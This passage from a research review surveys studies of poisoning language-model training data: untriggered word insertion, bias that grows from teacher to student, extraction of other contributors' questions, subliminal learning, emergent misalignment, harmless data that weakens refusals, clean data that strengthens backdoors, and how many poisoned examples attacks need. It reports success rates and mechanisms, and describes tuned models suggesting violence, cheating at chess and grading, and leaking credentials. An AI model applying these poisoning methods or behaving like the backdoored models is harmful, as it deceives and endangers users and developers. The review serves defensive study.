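At 500 words, the other choices give 16 combinations, all of which Sun and colleagues tested on 12 open-weight models with 2 billion to 32 billion weights. The mean attack success rate was 38.8%. For 11 of the 12 models, the best combination succeeded more than 70% of the time, and the highest rate was 91.5%. The exception, Mistral-7B, peaked at 57.1%. Vulnerability did not clearly rise or fall with model size.

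Mean spillover was 0.47%. Two models averaged more than 1%, but no combination exceeded 6.6%.

With a fixed word, average success rose from 26.0% when each poem mentioned it once to 57.7% when each mentioned it five times. With a category, it rose from 21.1% to 50.4%. Training makes each piece of a response more probable in turn, so each mention gives the model another chance to learn the planted word. The scoring probably contributes too, because a model that has learned to insert the word in several places needs to insert it only once to count as a success.

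A category sometimes worked better than a fixed word. With five mentions per poem, models trained to insert any recent year succeeded 77.9% of the time, compared with 64.5% for models trained on 1997 alone. The ten poisoned poems contained only seven different years, but the tuned models used 39 on average, and 82% of those were not in the poems. A defender who found one suspicious year and searched for it would miss most of the behaviour. But models trained to insert the names of male pop singers mostly repeated the few in the poisoned poems, and succeeded only 12.7% of the time, compared with 50.4% for a single fixed name.

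Longer responses weakened the attack. With one mention of a fixed word, the average success rate was 33.7% for 100-word poems, 26.0% for 500-word poems and 11.4% for 1,000-word poems. The planted word makes up about 1% of a 100-word poem but only 0.1% of a 1,000-word one, so the rest of the text has much more influence on training.

Long poems are also harder to write, which might have explained the decline, so Sun and colleagues kept the task and length the same and changed only the position of the planted word. In 1,000-word poems, confining it to the first fifth raised one model's success from 13.2% to 45.6% with a year and from 15.4% to 55.6% with a country, increases that difficulty alone can't explain. Confining the word to the last fifth also helped, with rates of 32.2% and 43.8%, so a predictable position may matter more than an early one. The effect of length also varied. This model's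 success with the year was lowest, at 4.4%, in 500-word poems.

Poems were the easiest of the three target tasks to poison. Mean success fell to 22.0% when the model had to expand a summary into a story, and to 12.3% when the story had to include a set of facts. A poem written from a title of about three words can mention almost anything, whereas a list of facts determines much of a story's content.

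Sun and colleagues also tried to predict from an attack's design alone whether its success would be high, medium or low, so that a defender would not have to train a model each time. A program trained only on the results for poems was right 47.9% of the time for one story task and 37.8% for the other. Adding input length and training on the other two tasks each time raised these figures to 74.7% and 82.6%. This is promising, but three tasks are too few to show that input length is a reliable guide.

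The set-up probably favours the attacker, because the 1,000 clean examples contained no poems and the models therefore saw only poisoned ones during tuning. A real dataset might include hundreds of clean poems that would counteract them. Sun and colleagues checked that the original models never used the planted words on other tasks, but they don't report how often those models used them in poems. This omission hardly matters for "Guatemala", but it matters more for "birds", the fixed word for animals, because many ordinary poems contain it anyway.

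The results also depend heavily on the tuning method. The team trained adapters in all of these experiments. In a comparison on three models, adapters gave a mean success rate of 43.1%, while tuning all of the weights gave 4.7%. Sun and colleagues think adapters concentrate the effect of the poison because they have far fewer numbers to adjust. The adapters also trained at ten times the learning rate (the size of each adjustment), so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause. Adapters are also the more popular method, at least for Qwen models.

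### Why benchmark scores barely change

Sun and colleagues tested all 12 models before and after poisoning on MMLU and two other multiple-choice tests, which cover school science and everyday situations. Scores changed by an average of 1.0 percentage point and improved slightly in 16 of the 36 comparisons. The largest change was an improvement of 3.4 points. Unlike the OPT models, these models scored well above chance, so serious damage would have been visible.

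The tests did not detect the poison because none of them involved writing a poem. The models learned nothing false about science from the ten poisoned examples, and the planted words almost never appear outside poems. A poetry test might miss the problem too, since a competent poem that mentions 1997 would still get a good mark.

A tester would have a better chance by collecting many responses to the same task and comparing them with the base model's. But the tester would need to pick the right task, and a general-purpose model can do thousands. The auditing method in *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) already builds on *PoisonForge* by assuming the same kind of attacker.

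### Bias that grows from teacher to student

Distillation means training a small, cheap student model on a larger teacher's responses, as with the teacher agents above. Chaudhari, Hayes and colleagues (2025), in *Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models*, found that a bias can pass from teacher to student and appear more often in the student's responses than in the teacher's. The attacker poisons only the teacher's dataset and has no access to the student's.

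The teacher was a 9-billion-parameter version of Google's open model Gemma 2. Its dataset had 10,000 examples, including 25 poisoned review summaries that recommended a made-up shop. For example, after summarising a complaint about glass that broke and cut the buyer's feet, the model might suggest looking for alternatives at that shop. The 2-billion-parameter student trained on 5,000 of the teacher's responses across ten tasks.

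The teacher advertised the shop in 69.4% of its review summaries, and the student did so in 76.9%. Neither mentioned it on other tasks. On its own, the 7.5-point gap could be chance, because results varied across three runs by about 10 points for the teacher and 7 for the student. But the bias also grew from teacher to student in three other pairings of Gemma and Qwen models, in one case from 55.6% to 74.6%, and with five other kinds of planted bias.

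The increase from teacher to student was much larger when the attacker wanted the advert to appear everywhere. This version used 50 poisoned examples from a mixture of tasks. On 50 tasks that neither model had trained on, the teacher added the advert to 5.6% of its responses and the student to 33.4%.

This may be because the advert was much more common in the student's training data than in the teacher's. It was in only 0.5% of the teacher's training examples, but the teacher put it in about 69% of its responses on the student's tasks, so roughly 3,450 of the student's 5,000 training examples would have contained it. Those examples also covered ten different tasks, and Wan and colleagues had already found that variety helps a planted behaviour spread. This doesn't fully explain why the student overtook the teacher on review summaries, since a student that imitated the teacher perfectly would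 only have matched its rate.

The student's owner would find this poison easier to spot than the teacher's owner would. Someone who read ten of the teacher's review summaries would see the same unfamiliar shop in about seven. Chaudhari and colleagues also trained models to show biases that would be harder to notice: setting children's poems in the United States, suggesting meat dishes when summarising recipe reviews, and writing password-generating code with weak randomness.

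In the experiments with these other biases, the team tuned all of the models' weights, and the teachers still showed the planted behaviour 46.8% to 82.8% of the time. Avoiding adapters is therefore not a dependable defence, despite the low rate in *PoisonForge*. A weakness of both studies is that the clean data came from tasks other than the target, so there were no clean examples of that task to offset the poison.

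### Extracting other contributors' data

Poison can also harm the other people who contribute to a dataset. Some developers train models on conversations donated by users or saved from the developers' own chat services. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (Furukawa and Oprea, September 2026) showed that one contributor can make the tuned model more likely to reveal questions that others submitted. Alina Oprea, of Northeastern University, also co-wrote *PoisonForge* and the distillation study, so much of the recent evidence on poisoning without triggers comes from one group of researchers.

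The attacker contributes normal questions with their answers. For each question, the attacker adds a second example in which somebody requests a question on that topic and the response is the original question. These extra examples teach the model to produce questions like those in its training data on request. Once the model is available, the attacker requests questions on several hundred topics, many times each. Some responses closely copy other contributors' questions, which the model has memorised.

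Furukawa and Oprea tested this on two public datasets, OpenMathInstruct, which contains math problems, and AceReason, which contains both math and coding problems. They added 50 poisoned examples to about 5,000 clean ones, or roughly 1%. The table gives the share of other contributors' questions that they recovered almost word for word.

| Model | OpenMathInstruct, no poison | OpenMathInstruct, poisoned | AceReason, no poison | AceReason, poisoned |
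|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion weights | 1.84% | 4.55% | 1.19% | 0.84% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 2.31% | 2.79% | 1.90% | 5.85% |
| Mistral Nemo, 12 billion | 1.85% | 3.15% | 1.21% | 5.97% |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 2.38% | 8.84% | 1.84% | 2.28% |

The models leaked some questions even without poisoning. Poisoning increased the leakage in seven of the eight cases, but by very different amounts. Before tuning, the models reproduced at most 0.51% of the questions, so lucky guesses explain little of the leakage.

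An attacker can recover more questions by collecting more responses. With 100 poisoned examples and an average of 1,000 responses per topic instead of 100, the attacker recovered 19.31% of the OpenMathInstruct questions from the smaller Qwen model. An attacker who can write only the user's side of a conversation, and must let the developer's chatbot write the responses, recovers fewer. With 100 poisoned examples, this attacker recovered 3.49% of those questions from the larger Qwen model, compared with 8.44% for an attacker who wrote both sides.

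The attack was also less consistent on a third dataset, a mix of general and financial questions, where it used common opening words instead of topics. Poisoning increased leakage from Llama and Mistral but slightly reduced it from both Qwen models. The questions in that dataset were short, and the models could already produce similar ones before tuning, so it is harder to tell whether a model memorized a question or produced a match by coincidence.

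Text filters missed most of the poisoned examples. Training the models on the answers alone had more effect. In the main experiments, the models also learned to predict the questions, which helped them memorise both questions and answers. With 100 poisoned examples, training on answers alone cut the smaller Qwen model's leak rate for OpenMathInstruct questions from 6.48% to 1.70%. However, training this way makes the attacks in *PoisonForge* stronger.

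A competitor can use stolen questions by asking the model to answer them and training another model on the answers. In one test, a model trained this way scored 31.0 on a measure of how closely its answers matched reference answers. The original tuned model scored 32.5 and the untuned one 24.0. But a model trained on questions extracted without poisoning scored 30.3, so poisoning added little for this purpose. The greater danger is to privacy, though Furukawa and Oprea tested the attack only on public mathematics and coding problems, not on private conversations.

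## Harmful effects from examples that look harmless

A reader can see what most of the poisoned examples described so far teach, because the shop's name is in the review summary and the attacker's command is in the coding session. But a dataset can also change a model's behaviour even if no single example looks dangerous. Training on lists of numbers can pass on a preference for owls, training on wrong answers about cooking can lead a model to give harmful advice on other subjects, and training on bullet-point answers can weaken its refusals. These effects seem to have different causes, so a defence against one may do little against the others.

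### Subliminal learning

In subliminal learning, a student model acquires a trait of its teacher from training data unrelated to that trait. Alex Cloud and colleagues first reported it in 2025. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual experiment. A researcher gives the teacher a standing instruction, for example that it loves wolves, and has it continue sequences of three-digit numbers. A filter removes responses that contain anything else. The student, a fresh copy of the same model, then trains on 10,000 of the remaining responses without receiving the instruction. In one version, 50.4% of the student's answers about its favourite animal mentioned wolves, up from 8.9% before training.

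The effect usually depends on the teacher and student starting from the same model. *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports Cloud and colleagues' finding that a preference for owls did not pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model.

Cloud and colleagues also gave a mathematical argument for why a shared start matters, and *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) sets out its core. Suppose the teacher and student begin with identical weights, and a small change *d* to those weights gives the teacher its trait. On an unrelated prompt, such as a list of numbers, the change shifts the teacher's output by about *Jd*. The matrix *J* records how far each output moves when each weight moves. A training step that brings the student's output closer to the teacher's then changes the student's weights by

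*s* = η*J*ᵀ*Jd*

where η is the learning rate. To check whether the student moves in the teacher's direction, multiply the two changes together weight by weight and add up the results:

*d* · *s* = η|*Jd*|²

A square cannot be negative, so the student's step never points away from the teacher's change, and it points partly along that change whenever the change affected the number lists. If *d* came from a small training step towards liking owls, copying the teacher's numbers also moves the student towards liking owls.

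The square appears only because the same *J* describes both models. A student with different starting weights would have a different matrix, and its step could point in any direction. This also suggests that the lists contain no code a person could decipher. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) notes that shuffling the numbers within each response destroys the signal.

The effect can occur without language, as in a small image classifier. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) describes a network that has ordinary outputs for recognising handwritten digits and some extra outputs with no purpose. Training this network, the teacher, on digits also changes its extra outputs, because they depend on the same inner layers. A student network starts from the same initial weights as the teacher and is trained only to copy the teacher's extra outputs on images of random noise. The student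 gets better at recognising digits even though it is never trained on images of them.

The argument covers only one small training step. Real training takes hundreds or thousands of steps, and the later ones are not guaranteed to keep pointing in the same direction. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) tracked the digit experiment step by step in 100 runs and found that the alignment lasts and helps transfer the trait.

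*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) explains more concretely how the trait passes between language models. An instruction to love cats shifts the teacher's activations (the intermediate numbers a model computes as it reads) in a roughly constant direction. Researchers call such a shift a steering vector, because adding it to a model's activations steers what the model writes. Training on the teacher's lists gives the student a similar shift. When the team removed the shift while the teacher wrote its lists, the student picked up almost none of the preference. The team also tested 16 animals, and preferences for the four whose vectors could not steer the original model did not transfer at all. Different models represent the same idea by different directions, which would explain why the trait rarely passes from one model to a different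 one.

*Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) supports this account but does not rule out other causes. Across 30 students, the similarity between the teacher's direction and the student's was 0.63, where 1 means identical. The students moved about a quarter of the way along the teacher's direction.

Unrelated data can also transmit more serious traits than a fondness for cats. Dubiński and colleagues trained a teacher to answer in French when a prompt contained a woman's name, then trained a student on the teacher's number lists. The student answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with women's names and on none with men's names, so part of the backdoor had transferred even though neither its trigger nor behaviour appeared in the data. In another experiment, the teacher cheated at computer chess, and its student tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original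 model.

These two students trained on the teacher's probabilities for the 32 most likely next pieces of text at each point. A shared instruction dataset usually provides less information, because it records only the piece the teacher chose. A text-only version of the French experiment used 4.5 million lists instead of 90,000.

The same team's letter-counting experiment is closer to what happens on a marketplace. A teacher model trained to count letters wrote ordinary answers to 11,000 instructions from Alpaca, and the team removed anything about counting or spelling. A student model trained on the text of those answers improved from 27.3% to 44.1% at counting letters. A control student, trained on the original model's answers to the same instructions, scored 26.6%.

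Nief and colleagues doubt that subliminal learning reliably passes on behaviour. In their experiments, it disappeared when they tuned all of the weights instead of an adapter, and it weakened when the adapter was too small or too large. Removing the default Qwen system prompt used in training also weakened it, reducing how often one student model mentioned wolves from 50.4% to 12.9% of the time.

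An attacker would therefore have to guess which model a stranger will tune and with what settings. The popularity of Qwen adapters makes this guess more feasible, but planting the behaviour openly would usually be easier. Accidental transfer may be the more common problem, since many instruction datasets consist of another model's responses. Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, studied unwanted behaviours in Google's Gemini, including blackmail in an artificial test. For some small sets of prompts, having a different teacher model write the responses removed the behaviour, but deleting the prompts did not. They consider subliminal learning as one of several explanations.

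### Emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment occurs when training on a narrow fault makes a model behave badly on unrelated subjects. Unlike subliminal learning, it doesn't require a teacher that shares the student's weights. It depends on the meaning of the examples, even when their faults are small or look harmless.

Jan Betley and colleagues discovered the effect in 2025 by tuning models on programming tasks in which the responses contained code with security flaws and did not mention them. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the tuned GPT-4o went on to suggest violence as a way to make quick money, tell users to electrocute themselves and argue for wiping out humanity, although none of this was in the training data.

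Betley and colleagues also trained models on secure code, and on insecure code that the user had requested for teaching purposes. Neither dataset had the same effect, according to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025). The second control shows that flawed code alone was not enough to cause the damage, which came from giving flawed code to somebody who had not asked for it.

Researchers usually measure the effect by asking the tuned model open-ended questions and having another model score each response from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. A response typically counts as misaligned if it scores above 50 for coherence and below 30 for alignment. Many studies use fewer than ten questions, and the rate of misaligned responses can change a lot with the questions, the judge model and the cut-offs, so rates from different studies are hard to compare.

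A single overall rate also doesn't show what kinds of harm a model does. Domingues and colleagues tuned eight models on each of thirteen datasets and tested them for eight behaviours, including deception, discrimination and dangerous advice. Some models had almost the same overall rate but very different mixes of these behaviours. Matched control models, trained on the same prompts with good responses, showed almost no change.

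#### Explanations of the cause

One popular explanation is that the base model has already learned to imitate malicious characters from its pretraining text, and that the narrow training strengthens this persona. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) summarises a related argument that models learn broad misalignment from narrow examples because it is a more stable solution than misbehaving only in code, and fits the training examples better. In support, researchers found that models trained on different bad datasets had shifted in nearly the same internal direction.

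Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue against both ideas. They found similar directions in models trained on bad medical and bad financial advice (a similarity of 0.77). The directions for medical advice and insecure code were unrelated (−0.04), and removing the insecure-code direction from the medical model made it more misaligned. The earlier agreement may therefore have come from the datasets' shared advice format.

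Their own explanation starts with how the base model represents text. They averaged its activations over the training prompts and measured how far each test prompt was from that average. The closer a prompt was, the worse the tuned model's response tended to be, with an average correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. A model that had only taken on an evil persona should be evil on all prompts, and models instructed to be evil showed no such correlation. Rewriting the training data in another format, for example by turning medical advice into code, cut misalignment by 52.5% on average, even though the content stayed the same.

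The most recent account, from November 2026, concerns what the model represents as true. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) produced wrong answers to questions about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sports, and sorted them into five levels from slightly wrong to nonsensical. They tuned a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model on each level. In mathematics, the share of misaligned responses to unrelated questions rose from 4% at the mildest level to more than 60% at the most severe. The other subjects showed the same trend.

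After training, the models gave wrong answers when writing in their own words, but they still assigned higher probability to the right answers on multiple-choice questions. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues think this conflict causes the misalignment. A model that learns to state what it represents as false may be learning something more general about dishonesty.

To test the idea on more realistic data, they chose 12 facts from recent news for which the base model strongly preferred the true outcome. For each fact, they built two datasets that asserted the same false outcome. For the first, they told the model writing the responses to assert the falsehood and never admit that it was false. For the second, they gave it a coherent description of a world where the outcome was true. They deleted these instructions before training. The second dataset caused less misalignment for 11 of the 12 facts.

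They also trained a probe, a simple program that uses a model's activations to estimate how strongly the model represents a statement as true. The more strongly a model still represented the real outcome as true after the first kind of training, the more misaligned it was. The correlation was 0.96, excluding one exception, a fact about Pluto.

This account fits the insecure-code controls fairly well. Presenting flawed code as a normal answer conflicts with what the model has learned about security, while providing it for a security lesson does not. But the evidence for the account is mostly correlational, and the two false datasets differ in wording as well as in how convincing they are. The account may also be compatible with Li and colleagues' findings, because conflict could determine how much misalignment a dataset causes and distance could determine where that misalignment appears. Domingues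 and colleagues describe the cause as contested because supporters of each account have used different models and data.

If the conflict account is right, an honest person could cause the problem by teaching a model a new fact that contradicts what it learned earlier. An attacker could also cause it deliberately with wrong answers about sport, which contain no harmful content for a filter to detect. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026), a separate stress test at Anthropic, showed that training data can pass safety screening and still make a model misaligned.

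### Ordinary data that weakens refusals

Developers train chat models to refuse dangerous requests, but further training on entirely correct, harmless answers can partly undo this. The model then helps with dangerous requests more often, though it doesn't start suggesting violence unprompted.

In *What is in Your Safe Data?*, He, Xia and Henderson (2024) studied which harmless-looking examples do the most damage. They used Llama 2 and two public instruction datasets, Alpaca and Dolly, and removed openly harmful content by keyword. They ranked the remaining examples in two ways, one of which was by how closely their internal representations in the model resembled those of harmful responses.

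The other compared gradients, the changes each example would make to the weights. After a small training step on an example *z*, the loss on another example *z′* falls by about

η *g*(*z*) · *g*(*z′*)

where *g* is the gradient for each example. If the gradients of a list of study tips and a harmful response point the same way, training on the tips also makes the harmful response more likely, although the two have no subject in common. He and colleagues looked for gradients that resembled those of harmful responses and differed from those of refusals.

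They tuned the model on the top 100 examples from each ranking and gave it 520 harmful requests. The table shows how often it complied fully, as judged by GPT-3.5 and averaged over five runs.

| Training data | Alpaca | Dolly |
|---|---|---|
| 100 random examples | 13.0% | 8.2% |
| 100 chosen by representation | 71.0% | 31.8% |
| 100 chosen by gradient | 66.5% | 53.3% |
| The whole dataset | 34.6% | 44.8% |

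The original model complied with none of the requests. Training on 100 openly harmful examples, which any checker would reject, raised compliance to 65.8%, so the most harmful selection from Alpaca did at least as much damage. Results for Dolly varied widely between runs.

Most of the selected examples were lists, bullet points or mathematics. Answers to dangerous requests are often step-by-step lists, which may partly explain why these examples were selected. The ranking can also help users find safer examples, since the 100 Alpaca examples at the bottom of the gradient ranking produced a rate of only 3.8%, below that of the random examples. *DataShield* (2026) develops a related way to find risky examples in the same two datasets before training.

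The problem also occurs in models newer than Llama 2. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that tuning on school-level math problems substantially weakened the safety of Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, though less than harmful data did.

*Safety Offset Learning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found that earlier harmless datasets had a fairly modest effect in its tests, and that a moderation system flagged examples in some of them. The researchers argue that the change in behaviour matters more than the subject of the examples. If a model would initially refuse a harmless request, training it to answer can teach it to refuse less in general, including when requests are dangerous. The change has to be large, and the model must not be able to fit the examples through a superficial feature they share. Under those conditions, harmless data substantially weakened the refusals of three Llama and Qwen models.

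People with good intentions could cause this harm by accident. Users often complain that models refuse reasonable questions, and the obvious remedy is to train on a dataset of such questions with helpful answers. Wang and colleagues warn about roughly this kind of training. The remedy would seem to work if the tuned model were tested only on reasonable questions.

### Homeopathic learning

People often mix a downloaded dataset with other data. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, November 2026) reports that adding clean examples to a poisoned dataset can strengthen the poison's effect. The title refers to the false belief in homeopathy that diluting a remedy makes it stronger.

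The main experiment combined subliminal learning with a trigger. The researchers instructed Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion weights, to respond only in German, and had it continue number lists for a user called Michael. A filter kept only lists of numbers, so the data contained no German. A fresh copy of the model then trained on 5,000 of these lists, but it never answered in German afterwards, even when the user was called Michael.

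The team then had the original model, without the German instruction, continue number lists for users with other names or no name. When they added 100,000 of these clean lists to the same 5,000 poisoned ones, the student answered Michael in German 72.0% of the time and always answered everyone else in English.

The student still produced no German when trained on the 5,000 poisoned lists alone for as many steps as the full mixture, so more training doesn't explain the difference. The number of poisoned lists doesn't explain it either, because training on 100,000 of them without clean ones produced German at most 4.0% of the time.

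In another version, the team kept the total at 30,000 lists and changed only the poisoned share. The attack success rate was 0% when none were poisoned, peaked at 58.7% when 30% were, and fell back to 0% when all were. The height of the peak is uncertain, since a second set of runs gave 36.7% for the same share.

#### Why contrast teaches the condition

Every poisoned example asks for a number list and comes from Michael. The German instruction slightly changed the numbers, and either feature could account for that change. The request for a list makes up most of the prompt, while the name is a single word, so training can more easily fit the data by associating the change with the task. When Michael later asks for a story, the task has changed and the student answers in English.

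The clean lists involve the same task without the German teacher's influence, so the task cannot explain the difference, which leaves only the name. When the name appears in a request for a story, the German appears too.

Clarke and colleagues express this as a simple statistical model. The fraction *L* of the teacher's trait that the student shows in conversations containing the trigger is

*L* = 1 / (1 + *c*/*n_p* + *c*/(*a* + *q n_c*))

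Here *n_p* and *n_c* are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and *q*, which ranges from 0 to 1, measures how closely the clean task matches the poisoned one. The constant *a* represents how difficult it is for training to attach the trait to the task, and *c* represents how difficult it is to attach the trait to the name, with *a* much smaller than *c*.

With *a* = 50 and *c* = 1,500, the formula gives *L* = 1/(1 + 0.3 + 30), or about 3%, for 5,000 poisoned lists and no clean ones. Adding 100,000 closely matched clean lists shrinks the last term from 30 to 0.015 and raises *L* to about 76%. If the clean data is unrelated, *q* is 0 and *L* stays at 3% however much is added. The team chose the constants for illustration, so the closeness of 76% to the measured 72.0% is little evidence for the formula, but it predicts the rise and fall seen in the experiments.

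Two further tests support the explanation. Removing the names from all the examples reduced the rate of German to zero in all nine settings, including some where it had been above 90%. Replacing the clean lists with general instructions from Alpaca also reduced it to zero. Replacing only half of the clean lists lowered the rate from 33.6% to 28.4% or 10.4%, depending on who had written the Alpaca answers.

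#### Other experiments and their limits

The effect also occurs outside number lists and subliminal learning. In each row below, clean examples of the same kind made the behaviour more common when the trigger was present.

| Experiment | Trigger | Poison alone | With clean examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| German from number lists, Gemma 3 | A name | 0% | 98.7% |
| Old-fashioned views from bird names, Qwen3-8B | A name | 8.1% | 71.9% |
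| Misalignment from cheating on tasks, Qwen3-8B | A standing instruction | 6.7% | 15.7% |
| Digits misread as 7, small classifier | A white patch | 9.8% | 60.5% |

The bird experiment used 600 examples in which the response was an outdated bird name from a nineteenth-century book, and 20,000 in which it was a name from the same book that is still in use. When the trigger was present, the model discussed subjects such as medicine and politics as if it were still the nineteenth century. The true rate is probably lower than 71.9%, because the model-based grading was lenient. In a check of 220 responses from a related set of runs, a human rater agreed with only 55.5% of the positive grades.

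The cheating experiment is the most relevant to safety, though its effect was the smallest. In the poisoned examples, a model gamed the grading of its work under a standing instruction that encouraged this. Developers sometimes include such an instruction on purpose, so that the model connects the cheating with the instruction and behaves well without it. When 20% of the examples were poisoned and the rest were honest, the tuned model gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 15.7% of the time under that instruction, compared with 4.3% for the untuned model. Under an ordinary instruction, the tuned model's rate fell to 4.5%, so a normal safety test would have missed the problem.

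In the digit experiment, the team trained the classifier on patched images of 0 to 4 labeled 7 and tested it on patched images of 5, 6, 8 and 9. Adding 9,000 clean images of 0 to 4 raised the error rate sixfold. Adding 9,000 clean images of the other digits lowered it to 6.2%, which again suggests that the clean data has to match the poison.

Gemma 3 began to learn the German backdoor from about 50,000 poisoned lists without any clean data, which the formula does not predict. Some poisoned data is always necessary, and Qwen3-8B needed about 500 poisoned lists when trained with 100,000 clean ones. When poisoned examples are very rare, adding more clean data can weaken the backdoor again.

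The team used small models and its own constructed data in all the language experiments, and trained adapters in nearly all of them. When the team tuned all of Gemma 3's weights, the German backdoor appeared, contrary to what Nief and colleagues' results would suggest, but in most runs it faded as training continued.

Clean data would probably still weaken the poison in *PoisonForge*, which had no trigger. The danger is greatest when the poison has a distinguishing feature but otherwise closely resembles the clean data. A cautious user could tune a model on a downloaded dataset, find no change in its behaviour, and then create the backdoor by adding their own clean examples of the same task. Clarke and colleagues suggest removing features that reveal where examples came from, such as distinctive templates, before mixing datasets, but they have not tested this.

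## How many poisoned examples are needed

Ten poisoned examples make up 1% of a dataset of 1,000 but only 0.01% of a dataset of 100,000. If the share matters, an attacker has to plant 1,000 examples in the larger dataset to get the same effect, and the dataset's owner can dilute the poison by adding clean data. If the absolute number matters, ten examples have the same effect in both datasets. The larger dataset may then be the easier target, because it probably takes in material from more people.

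Most of the experiments described so far can't separate the effect of the number of poisoned examples from the effect of their share of the dataset, because the size of the dataset hardly changed. Sun and colleagues, for example, doubled the number of poisoned examples from 10 to 20 for one model and one story task. Success rose in seven of eight versions of the attack, in one case from 4.8% to 28.6%, but the share of poisoned examples had doubled too. Separating the two effects requires changing the amount of clean data while keeping the poisoned examples the same.

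### Pretraining

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested how many poisoned examples are needed in pretraining. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and gave larger models proportionally more text, as developers normally do. The largest model therefore trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text, each containing a trigger followed by gibberish.

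Models of every size tested produced gibberish after the trigger when their training data included 250 poisoned documents, but the attack failed with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest model's. The backdoor was no weaker in the largest model, even though the poisoned share was more than 20 times smaller.

Producing gibberish is a crude behavior, so the team also tested a backdoor that switches the model from English to German. They resumed pretraining Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion weights, on data that was between 0.1% and 5% poisoned. The attack's success again tracked the number of poisoned examples used in training. Somewhat more of them were needed when they were concentrated in fewer batches, possibly because training updates the weights once per batch, so the same number of poisoned examples produces fewer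 updates.

More complicated behaviour may need much more poisoned data. Zhang backdoored command-line agents by poisoning 0.1% of their pretraining text, but when the share was 0.01% or less, the trigger made the agents run the attacker's command on at most 1.4% of prompts. Even 0.01% is a larger share than 250 documents made up in any of the gibberish experiments. The complexity of the behaviour may not be the only reason, because Zhang's models also went through several rounds of clean training before the test, and each result at the lower shares comes from a single run.

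### Instruction tuning

People who download marketplace datasets are more likely to be fine-tuning a model than pretraining one. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion weights to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. Raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made very little difference to how many poisoned examples the attack required. They got the same result with GPT-3.5, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's public service. They also tested a backdoor that made GPT-3.5 switch to German. Its success rate passed 80% at between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples.

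The team fitted a formula to the Llama results. With *k* poisoned examples in a dataset of *n*, the attack success rate *A* was roughly

*A* = 0.86 × *n*^(−0.86^*k*)

Solving for *k* gives

*k* = [ln(ln *n*) − ln(ln(0.86/*A*))] / 0.151

The size of the dataset enters the formula only as the logarithm of a logarithm, which grows extremely slowly. Going from 1,000 to 100,000 examples raises ln(ln *n*) from 1.93 to 2.44, so the attacker needs between three and four more poisoned examples, whatever the target success rate. The corresponding formula for GPT-3.5 gives an increase of about five. It also predicts 80% success with 32 to 37 poisoned examples, well below the 50 to 90 that Souly and colleagues observed, so it is a better guide to the trend than to the exact number. They warn that other formulas could fit the same data.

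The number of poisoned examples needed is constant only for a given way of training. In the GPT-3.5 experiment with 1,000 examples, raising the learning rate sixteenfold cut the number needed for 80% success from 90 to 20. Poisoned examples worked best when shuffled in with the clean data and mostly failed when they all came first, because the later clean training gradually removed their effect. Longer training helps the attacker. In Wan and colleagues' James Bond experiments, the same 100 wrongly labelled examples gave a 21.4% success rate after two passes through the data and 92.8% after ten.

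*SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) tested the claim on an agent by tuning a Qwen3 model with 4 billion weights to do the job the user asked for, but also leak the user's credentials once the system date reached a chosen year. The 161 training runs used between 25 and 3,181 poisoned examples and between 795 and 3,181 clean ones. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples reached a 90% success rate, even though poison made up nearly half of some of those datasets. From about 1,000 poisoned examples, success was common. Between 750 and about 1,000, success depended on chance, and four runs with the same numbers of clean and poisoned examples had success rates ranging from 23% to 99.7%.

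This supports the view that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the data, though the clean data varied only fourfold, compared with a hundredfold in the Llama experiment. The number needed also depends heavily on the attack. The simulated shop assistant described earlier leaked customer details in 97.1% of tasks after 100 poisoned examples, a tenth as many. One likely reason is that each poisoned conversation in *SilentCall* was a copy of a clean one with a different year and one extra command, so the model had to detect a very small difference.

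The one effect of clean data in *SilentCall* was to keep the backdoor hidden. When there were at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones, 31 of the 36 successful backdoors had a spillover rate of 2% or less, compared with 7 of 27 when there were fewer. A larger clean dataset can therefore help an attacker who already has enough poisoned examples.

### When clean data might protect

The word-counting program that Wan and colleagues used to choose their poisoned examples suggests why diluting them with clean data has so little effect. In that program, a text changes the trigger's weight only if it contains the trigger, so a hundred thousand clean examples without it leave the weight unchanged. A language model is more complicated, and clean training can gradually remove a backdoor, as the experiments on order show. But clean examples without the trigger give the model little training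 signal to unlearn what the trigger means.

The same reasoning suggests that clean data should protect the model if it contains the trigger and contradicts the poison. Thousands of honest kettle reviews that name the brand, some with unfavourable summaries, would pull the brand's weight back towards zero. The experiments on the constant number of poisoned examples don't test this, because their triggers were phrases or dates that did not appear in the clean examples. In the Llama experiment, the clean data that grew a hundredfold was also ordinary, harmless instructions, while the team kept the number of refused harmful requests equal to the number of poisoned examples.

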